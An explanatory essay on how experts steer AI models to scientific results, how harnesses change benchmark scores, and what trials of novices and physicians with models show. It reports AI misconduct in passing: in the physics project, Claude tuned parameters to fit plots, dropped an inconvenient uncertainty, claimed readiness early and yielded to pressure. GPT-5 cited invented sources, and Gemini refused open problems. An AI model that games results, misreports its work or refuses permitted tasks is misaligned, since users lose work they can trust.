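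ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, now uses two scaffolds. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for that model of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

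With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and was lowest with effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, the score was 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but setting effort to "none" gave 35.2%, twice the score at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

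The scores of three models from October and November 2026 show how this can change a ranking. The Standard scores below, and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. That score is almost certainly from an adapter run, because it is so far above Fable's Standard score.

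| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by about 11 points with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 with the adapters. (Zvi Mowshowitz gave Fable's Standard score as 79% in November, which leaves the order unchanged.) An article that compared Astra's 100% with the adapters to Fable's 81.2% with the Standard harness would report a 19-point lead for Astra, most of it due to the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage made this kind of mistake, comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

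The adapters also reduce the spread between the three models from 31 points to less than 3. This is partly because scores can't exceed 100%, so the games no longer separate models that can remember what they have worked out. Reversals like this may be uncommon on other tests. Starace cites Ndzomga, who evaluated 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made exact scores hard to predict but left the models' ranking stable.

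According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is fine if testers clearly report the settings and costs. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions. The adapter score is closer to what a scientist will get from a finished product, since OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A laboratory that writes its own loop has to check that the loop keeps the model's reasoning between steps. If it doesn't, the software deletes what the model learned from its experiments, and the model may look unable to learn from them.

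## How do experts steer a model to a scientific result?

In published transcripts, scientists who have chosen a problem simplify it, split it into parts, supply context, object to errors, redirect the search, verify the result and decide when to stop. Of these contributions, recognising a wrong answer seems to depend most on expertise. Telling the model how to find the right answer helps less reliably and sometimes hinders it. These accounts show that such steering can work, but not how often, because nearly all of them come from people who got a result worth publishing.

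### A warm-up for a black hole equation

The moon raises tides on the Earth, and physicists use quantities called Love numbers to measure how strongly a body deforms under such a pull. In general relativity, a black hole's Love numbers are zero if the pull is steady, a surprising result that physicists often attribute to hidden symmetries. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, therefore looked for the symmetries of the equation for a steady wave $\psi$ around a rotating black hole:

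$$\partial_r\left[\Delta\,\partial_r\psi\right] + \partial_x\left[(1-x^2)\,\partial_x\psi\right] = 0, \qquad \Delta = r^2 - 2Mr + a^2$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre, $x$ is the cosine of the angle from the rotation axis, $M$ is the black hole's mass and $a$ measures its spin. A symmetry of an equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had found three surprising symmetries by hand. In the GPT-5 report by Bubeck and colleagues, he describes testing whether GPT-5 Pro could find them without access to his paper.

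He asked for the equation's Lie point symmetries, which are continuous ones such as shifts and rotations. After five minutes the model replied that there were none apart from trivial rescalings. Lupsasca then opened a new conversation and asked about the same equation without the black hole. Setting $M$ and $a$ to zero leaves ordinary flat space. In terms of the distance $\rho$ from the axis and the height $z$ along it, the equation becomes

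$$\partial_\rho^2\psi + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\partial_\rho\psi + \partial_z^2\psi = 0$$

In empty space, the equation has three symmetries. Moving a solution up or down the axis gives another solution, because empty space has no special height. Enlarging a solution also gives another solution, because empty space has no special size. The third symmetry is less obvious and amounts to turning space inside out, shifting it and turning it back. GPT-5 Pro found all three in ten minutes. Lupsasca then repeated his original question, and after 18 minutes the model gave the correct symmetries for the black hole.

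A black hole has a definite position and size, so one would expect it to destroy both of the obvious symmetries. They survive because the two equations are really the same equation in different coordinates. If we define

$$\rho = \sqrt{\Delta\,(1-x^2)}, \qquad z = (r-M)\,x$$

the black hole equation turns exactly into the flat one, and each flat symmetry turns into one of Lupsasca's. His questions didn't mention this substitution, so the model had to find it or do equivalent work.

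Choosing the warm-up still took expertise, because other simplifications would have been useless. Setting only the spin to zero, which looks like a natural first step, would have left the equation just as hard, because it depends on mass and spin only through $M^2 - a^2$ when $r$ is measured from $M$. Lupsasca needed a case in which the symmetries survive and are easy to see. Having already solved the problem helped him choose one and let him recognize that the model's first answer was wrong. Another physicist might have tried flat space out of habit, or might have believed the first answer and stopped. Lupsasca reports only one attempt at each version, so luck may explain part of the improvement.

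Sébastien Bubeck, Mark Sellke and Steven Yin gave GPT-5, running in a research scaffold, a warm-up before an open problem about trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. A tree with five vertices can have three shapes. Let $S$, $P$ and $Y$ be the number of times each shape occurs inside a larger tree. They first asked the model to prove a known result, that $Y$ is at most $9S + P$ plus a constant. With that proof in the prompt, they asked it to show that $29Y$ is at most $42P + 144S$ plus a constant, which was open, and it succeeded. They also rejected a few wrong proofs. Choosing this warm-up took little insight, since the paper that proved the first inequality had left the second as an open problem. They don't report trying the second inequality without the warm-up.

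### Plain requests

Some successful prompts contain almost no guidance. Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function $f$ by repeatedly stepping downhill:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \eta\,\nabla f(x_n)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $L$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of $f$ can change. The question is which step sizes guarantee that each step lowers $f$ by no more than the step before. The paper's first version proves that $\eta \le 1/L$ is enough and shows that the guarantee can fail above $1.75/L$. A later version closes the gap by proving that $\eta \le 1.75/L$ is enough.

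Bubeck attached the first version and asked the model to improve the condition on the step size without adding any hypotheses. After 18 minutes it had a correct proof for $1.5/L$. If $D_k$ is the amount by which step $k$ lowers $f$, and $g_k$ is the slope at that step, the proof arrives at

$$D_k - D_{k+1} \ge \left(\frac{3}{2L} - \eta\right)\lVert g_{k+1} - g_k \rVert^2$$

and the right-hand side can't be negative when $\eta \le 1.5/L$. Bubeck thinks most experts would have needed a few days for this.

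His request needed no knowledge of optimisation, but he had chosen a theorem that he knew could be improved, and the paper he attached showed that no bound above $1.75/L$ was possible. OpenAI's internal models, which can think for a few hours, later found the optimal $1.75/L$ from the question alone. The comparison isn't clean because the models were different, but longer thinking apparently more than made up for the missing context.

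*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more open-ended request. Two Google researchers gave Gemini a paper on assigning items to people as the items arrive one by one, and asked it to find an open question in the paper and solve it. The model picked a conjecture that one average can never exceed another, and built a counterexample with three items and two people in which the first average is 20.43 and the second is 20.30. The prompt also contained standard instructions about rigour, which Woodruff and colleagues don't reproduce.

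*Brute intelligence*, by the writer benn, describes a case from July 2026 with even less guidance. The mathematician Dmitry Rybin began a ChatGPT conversation with "You should do a breakthrough". He sent three more messages urging it on, two of which asked for a complete counterexample, and it disproved a conjecture. A persistent person with no mathematical training could have written most of these messages, but one rejected partial results, and Rybin had to know enough mathematics to tell that they were partial.

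All three requests had a clear target. A reader can check a counterexample or a better bound without knowing how the model found it, so the operator could leave the choice of method entirely to the model.

### Splitting the work and supplying context

A whole research paper was too much for the models of late 2025 to write from one request. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through one in December 2025. The paper concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide, and aimed to repair the prediction at a point in its distribution where the usual approximations produce nonsense. Schwartz first asked all the frontier models to write the paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed badly.

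He then set himself rules. He could send Claude only text, and he couldn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, although he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini. He had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

Three models drafted plans, merged the best ideas and divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary of each task in a separate file, which it could reread later instead of relying on a long conversation. So the models did most of the work of dividing the project into tasks, and Schwartz made sure that Claude followed the plan. At one point, Claude wrote that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first.

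In another case, the model's way of splitting a problem was better than the expert's. Christian Coester, a computer scientist at Oxford, studies a game in which a player tries to move as little as possible while staying inside a region that keeps changing in ways the player can't foresee. The question is how many times further than necessary the player may have to travel. For a game in $d$ dimensions, the known lower bound on this ratio was $\sqrt{d}$. With some help from GPT-5, Coester had raised the bound in two dimensions to $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ and was trying to extend the argument to three dimensions before attempting the general case.

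He explained the planar argument to GPT-5 and asked it to generalise to any number of dimensions. In its first response, the model suggested dividing the dimensions into pairs and using the planar argument on each pair in turn, which gives

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} \approx 1.11\sqrt{d}$$

Coester had to correct errors in the details. He thinks his focus on three dimensions may have made him miss this simple idea. The formula gives 1.57 for $d = 3$, which is worse than the known bound of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so the idea looks useless in the case he was studying. If he had told the model to start with three dimensions, the model might have missed the idea too.

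Experts also supply context. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt, wanted a formula for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. He had spent about six months deriving one for the even-numbered harmonics in the simplest case, and he asked GPT-5 Pro for the odd ones. After several hours without an answer, he stopped the run. He then repeated the prompt with an added sentence saying that his earlier paper had solved the even case, and the model answered in 40 minutes. Its formula for high harmonics was identical to his, but the model had derived it by a different method. The reference may have helped by indicating what kind of answer was needed, or the first run may have stalled.

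Context can also stop a model from attempting a problem. Woodruff and colleagues found that adding relevant papers made Gemini much better at proofs in specialised areas, but it sometimes recognised the statement as a conjecture from the paper and refused to attempt it because it was an open problem. They solved this by removing the paper and keeping only the statement and definitions. The expertise probably lies in knowing which definitions to keep. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture addressed the same difficulty by forbidding the model to answer that the problem was open.

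### Objections and changes of direction

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two theoretical computer scientists, asked GPT-5 how many parity checks it takes to detect every clique in a graph with $n$ vertices. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. A parity check picks out certain edges and detects any clique that contains an odd number of them. A random choice of about $n$ checks is enough, and GPT-5 kept answering that about $n$ were also necessary. It supported this with faulty proofs and an invented discussion on a question-and-answer website. When the researchers challenged one false step, it produced a correct and elegant proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ checks are necessary. The researchers later found that this many are also enough.

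They didn't know the answer when they objected, but they knew enough algebra to see that the step was false. Schwartz's most important objection was similar. The central formula of his paper was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system, and every later result depended on it. He told the model, "Your collinear sector is wrong", and asked it to derive the missing piece from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and everything that followed from it. Schwartz needed hours to verify that this was the problem, although the message took only a moment to write.

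The mathematician Timothy Gowers used GPT-5 Pro to find objections to his own ideas for constructing graphs that look random but contain no large cliques. It ruled out his first two proposals almost at once by describing a quick way to tell the resulting graphs from random ones. It also produced an argument that a third wouldn't work. Gowers found part of this argument believable without checking it carefully, and accepted the rest mainly because it agreed with his intuition. The model's answers to more open-ended questions were unhelpful. When he gave it only a rough idea for a proof, its answer tended to confirm the idea and include details that were wrong.

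An expert can ask a model a precise question that turns out to be the wrong one. For another problem, Gowers needed a compact set of functions, which roughly means that any infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a limit. GPT-5 proved in 22 seconds that a particular set was compact, which he estimates saved him between one and three hours. One of his research students then pointed out that the set was very small, containing only multiples of a single bell curve.

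Gowers noticed that GPT-5 had correctly answered the wrong question, so he relaxed the condition and asked again. This time GPT-5 gave a counterexample to show that the set wasn't compact, and he believed it until he began writing his account for the report. He put his doubt to GPT-5 Pro as a precise question, and the model proved that the counterexample failed. It then cited a nonexistent paper to support the conclusion that the relaxed set was compact after all. When he complained, it found a real paper that appears to contain the result he needed.

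Explaining a promising direction doesn't always work either. Before Coester's bound of $\pi/2$, the best known value in the plane was 1.5358, from an argument in which a line moves in three steps. He suggested to GPT-5 that the line should rotate continuously, but the model only proved 1.5358 again. However, a preview of its reasoning mentioned $\pi/2$ as a target without explaining why. Coester hadn't thought of that number, and he says it may have helped inspire the argument he then worked out. GPT-5 later fixed a technical difficulty in that argument more simply than he had planned to.

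In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao redirected ChatGPT throughout a conversation about the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomial formulas can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, but nobody could see at first glance why it works, and Tao wanted an explanation.

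Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, points out that Tao's messages are short, respond only to the gist of each answer, and rarely follow the model's suggestions about what to do next. Tao seldom contradicts the model directly, instead saying things like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". In one message that benn quotes, Tao asks why a determinant stayed so simple after two variables were removed, and says he would have expected a certain correction to appear. An outsider couldn't have asked this, because it depends on knowing what normally happens.

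Tao published his explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different pairs give the same product, and we can't reverse the multiplication globally. We can reverse it locally, because if we change one pair slightly, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. The rest of the post turns this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao says he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

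Goedecke concludes that knowledge of the subject is the most important skill in prompting. Tao's conversation supports this for understanding a result. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the counterexample already existed and Rybin got a new counterexample in the same month with almost no mathematical guidance. No one has tried both styles of prompting on the same problem.

### Checking the result and stopping

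Three days into his project, Schwartz had a professional-looking 20-page draft. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match. Later he asked for a plot with uncertainty bands, and Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

When asked to check its own work, Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz repeated "Check again" until it found nothing new. But if he pressed too hard, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. He made more progress by naming the standard cross-checks in his field, such as whether the formula reduces to known results in simple limits. Claude hadn't run these checks unprompted. Once he named them, each took about five minutes and revealed some bugs.

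Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught many errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) similarly asks two or three other models to find faults in an argument before he reads it critically. He doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In his experience, a model can surround one error with a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding that error takes expertise.

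A general prompt can lead a model to a fatal error in a paper if experts then judge the output. Woodruff and colleagues tested a Google model on a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough in building very short proofs that a computation is correct. They told the model to review the paper, check its own review for made-up errors, revise it, and repeat the process. The published instructions contain no cryptography. In its final review, the model identified a fatal flaw. One definition required two summaries to match for every possible random choice, but the construction made them match only with high probability, so an attacker could search for the exceptions and forge a proof. The model also flagged less relevant issues, and two outside cryptographers had to confirm which one was fatal.

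Deciding when to stop is hard for anyone who doesn't know the answer. Lupsasca could stop when the model's symmetries matched his own. Schwartz stopped when the results passed his cross-checks, after 110 drafts and two weeks. He estimates the project would have taken him three to five months alone. Tao's post still relies on a coordinate calculation at one step, and he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

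### Did the operator supply the answer?

A hint elicits a result if the model could have produced it without the hint, even if only rarely, and supplies the result if it contains an essential part that the model wouldn't have found. The most direct way to tell which happened is to remove each hint in turn and rerun the conversation many times. If the success rate falls from 60% to 10%, the model can evidently reach the result without the hint. If the rate falls to zero, the hint may have supplied something essential, although 30 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

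Some hints only reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a hint selects one of $k$ approaches, and the model succeeds with probability $a$ when it follows the hint. A model that picked one of the $k$ at random would succeed at least $a/k$ of the time. If $a$ is 60% and $k$ is 10, that is 6% per attempt, and 40 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. "Try flat space first" is probably a hint of this kind, but a page of correct algebra isn't, because the model has a negligible chance of guessing it. The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt, which may again take an expert.

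Researchers rarely publish such reruns, so readers usually have to ask instead what a person without expertise in the subject could have written.

| Case | What the operator added | Could a non-expert have written it? | How much of the answer did it contain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybin's conjecture | Requests to continue | Yes | None |
| Cryptography review | General instructions for reviewing | Yes | None |
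| Gradient descent | A paper and a request to improve its theorem | Yes | A starting point and an upper limit |
| Black hole symmetries | The flat-space version | Perhaps, as a lucky guess | The same symmetries in simpler coordinates |
| Parity checks | An objection to a false step | Probably not | It ruled out one argument |
| C-parameter | The location of an error | No | Where to look, but not the correct formula |
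| Cosmic strings | A reference to an earlier solution | Only someone who knew the paper | A reference to a formula of the same form |

Replacing the expert's hint with a generic one could help answer this question. For the black hole, the hint could be "solve a simpler version first", with the model left to choose the version. If the model then succeeded about as often, Lupsasca's choice of flat space wouldn't have mattered. Schwartz came close to running this experiment by accident. He repeatedly asked Claude to look for mistakes, and it reported that none were left while the central formula was still wrong. Only the specific objection worked, which is fairly good evidence that his expertise was necessary with that model.

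Both tests require a full record of what the operator did, but Coester couldn't share one of his conversations because of the terms of Oxford's ChatGPT licence. Nguyen, in *Physics Is All You Need?*, goes beyond a transcript and classifies each occasion that involved a physicist's supervision. Nguyen recorded 15 such occasions while Claude Code wrote about 2,100 lines of cosmology software over 12 working days, and the agent resolved ten of them without help.

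An answer can also come from the model's training data. GPT-5's proof about parity checks wasn't in Guruswami and Gopalan's objection, so it seemed to be the model's own discovery until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When asked in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, GPT-5 Pro gave the correct answer and cited Alon's paper.

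## Do expert users get better results than novices?

Subject experts usually still do better than novices when both use a model, but the model narrows the gap. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. In most of the biology and medical trials that tested the model alone, it scored higher than the people using it. On open problems, expertise seems to matter more for recognising a correct answer than for getting one.

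"Skill" with a language model can mean knowledge of the subject, practice with models, or a general ability to work with a partner, which includes guessing what the partner knows and needs to be told. A person can have one of these and lack another. For example, a retired chemist who has never used a chatbot knows the subject well but has no practice with models.

To see what users contribute, researchers give the same questions to people alone, to the model alone, and to people with the model. Suppose people score 50% alone, the model scores 80% alone, and people with the model score 70%. The uplift from using the model is 20 points, but the users would have gained another 10 by pasting each question into the model and copying its answer. Researchers also have to measure each person's knowledge and experience to find out which kind of skill matters, and few studies do all of this.

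### Novices on biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions. Ten people without a science background answered knowledge questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, each did longer computing tasks under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could use several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in mid-2025.

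Access to models raised novices' average accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On two tests, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question (27.7% to 22.2% and 41.3% to 31.0%). On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher (32.5% to 25.3%). Because the experts had no models, these scores don't compare expert users with novice users.

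The models usually did better alone than novices did using them. They scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the novices' score, and 60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench, another biology test. On these question sets, the models had only a plain prompt, so a participant could have matched them by pasting in the question and choosing the right model. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of this test's questions online, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

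Zhang and colleagues conclude that users weren't eliciting the models' best contributions. Poor prompting may be only part of the problem. About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some novices probably saw the right answer and rejected it. Participants were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time.

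### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked on five practical tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of summer 2025. The study has no score for the models alone because they could not do the physical laboratory work.

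Only 5.2% of the model group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

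The trial also provides some evidence on whether practice with models helps. All participants had four hours of training in using them before being assigned to groups. In cell culture, participants with more previous experience of models didn't benefit significantly more, and those who used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit could have gone undetected.

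Hong and colleagues suggest that using models effectively may take more prompting expertise than the participants had. They didn't vary the training, so this remains a guess. Text may also be a poor way to learn manual work, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. By the end, participants with access to models thought the models were less useful than they had in the second week, while those without access had become more convinced that models would have helped.

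Chat logs from new and experienced users could add evidence, but they rarely show whether the final answer was right. Some experienced users also kept using the model because it suited their work, so any better results may not be due to practice alone. A fair test of practice would train a random half of the users for several weeks and compare their results with the other half's.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

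In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they played a patient at home. The team asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use.

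When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people chose it in about 43%, with or without a model.

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two stages. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the model had incomplete information or misread it. Another 34 points or more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct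 suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them.

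This trial took place in autumn 2024, and all three models are long out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models and members of the public. Simulated participants wouldn't be an adequate substitute. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard.

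One possible remedy is to have the model ask the questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that interviews people about their symptoms. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the agent's prompt, ranging from a fixed medical interview to a free conversation. The developer does most of the elicitation, so the user only has to answer.

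### Physicians with and without a model

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to get good results from a model. In the first well-known trial with doctors, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had prompted badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

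In a second trial by Goh's group, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Physicians with the model still didn't outperform the model alone, according to the summary of these trials in *AI Consilium* (2026).

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) followed up the diagnostic trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, using the same kind of cases and scoring. They showed 70 physicians how to paste the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and commented on both. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, and 82% when they formed their own first. The model alone scored 87% according to the main text, or 90% according to the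 abstract, which wasn't significantly different from either group that used the model.

So a good procedure can close most of the gap. Pasting in the complete case avoids the omissions that hurt the Oxford participants, but Everett and colleagues had no group that used the model freely, so we can't tell which part of the procedure helped. They also found signs in the transcripts that the physician's answers influenced the model's supposedly independent opinion, even though the prompt told it to analyse the case before considering them. A user who wants a second opinion should probably leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

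GPT-4 is also an old model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 4 Scout, a newer but modest model, with a tool that looks up and cites medical sources. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions and could then revise their answers after seeing the model's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

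Their published counts also show how the model did on the same 736 decisions. The physicians were right at first in 521 of them, and the model was wrong in 48 of those. The physicians were wrong in the other 215, and the model was right in 171 of those. The model was therefore right in

$$521 - 48 + 171 = 644$$

decisions, or 87.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the physician or the model had it would have scored 94%.

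| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The pattern has exceptions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with GPT-4o and 32.4% without it. Students using GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. The trial used only three cases, so a single case that GPT-4o handled badly would have a large effect on the results. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a 21-point gain over internet search from a model they trained on rare diseases.

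Better answers on written cases may not lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimate slightly favoured the model, but the difference wasn't significant. Because treatment rarely failed, even a very good model could have lowered the failure rate only slightly.

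### Why a knowledgeable user can lower the score

When a user and a model disagree, the user has to decide whom to believe. Let $h$ be the user's accuracy alone and $m$ the model's. When only the model is right, the user accepts its answer with probability $a$, and when only the user is right, the user resists the model with probability $r$. If their errors are independent and the conversation produces no new answers, the user's accuracy with the model is

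$$hm + (1-h)\,m\,a + h\,(1-m)\,r$$

A user might be right 70% of the time and handle disagreements with the model correctly 65% of the time ($a = r = 0.65$). With a model that is right 60% of the time, this user scores 72%, better than either alone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same user scores 85%, five points below the model, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject. Even with a perfect model, this user would score only about 90%.

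The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were close to this example. They accepted the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model, they accepted 76.9% of its correct answers, compared with 34.0% otherwise, but rejected only 34.8% of its wrong answers, compared with 92.0% otherwise. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so some of these differences may reflect how convincing the answers were in other ways.

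For a novice who knows almost nothing, $h$ is close to zero and the score is roughly $ma$. The score then depends almost entirely on accepting the model's answer, which fits the finding that novices who deferred to the model did better on biology questions. Deferring would be dangerous with a model that is often wrong.

### Who gains most?

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is the study that best separates the kinds of skill. It analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, people gained 24 points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama. People with GPT-4o also beat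 GPT-4o alone, as the formula predicts for a model that makes this many errors. Both models are old, and a current one would leave far fewer errors for people to correct.

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with a model. They used item response theory, the method Ríos-García and colleagues applied to models, which estimates ability and question difficulty together. Two abilities predicted held-out answers much better than one. The correlation between them was 0.34, so solo ability explains only about 12% of the differences in how well people do with a model. However, most participants had answered only three questions alone. Among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64 and the share was 41%.

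Models helped the weakest participants most, and they helped everyone most on the hardest questions. Riedl and Weidmann say that models shrank the gap in skill by 59%, but that figure is the fall in variance, and the standard deviation fell by about 35%. People who did best alone were still likely to be among the best with a model, but an advantage in solo ability led to only about half as large an advantage when working with one. The gap narrowed partly because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

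A small study of doctors found the same narrowing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of seniority diagnosed five cases. The junior doctors did significantly worse than the blood specialists at first, but the differences were no longer significant after everyone had seen the model's suggestions. With only seven people at each level, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

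To explain why some people work better with models, Riedl and Weidmann looked at people's prompts for signs of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what someone else knows. Here it means adapting a message to what the model knows or lacks. Other language models scored the prompts for it. People with higher scores did better with a model but not significantly better alone. When someone scored higher than usual on a question, the model's reply also tended to be better.

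This is the best evidence so far for a general ability to work with a partner, but it is fairly weak. Theory-of-mind scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't predict, which accounts for about 5% of its variation. The scores come from the prompts, so they may partly measure how clear the prompts were. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for length, readability and spelling, but acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause.

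### Is subject knowledge the main prompting skill?

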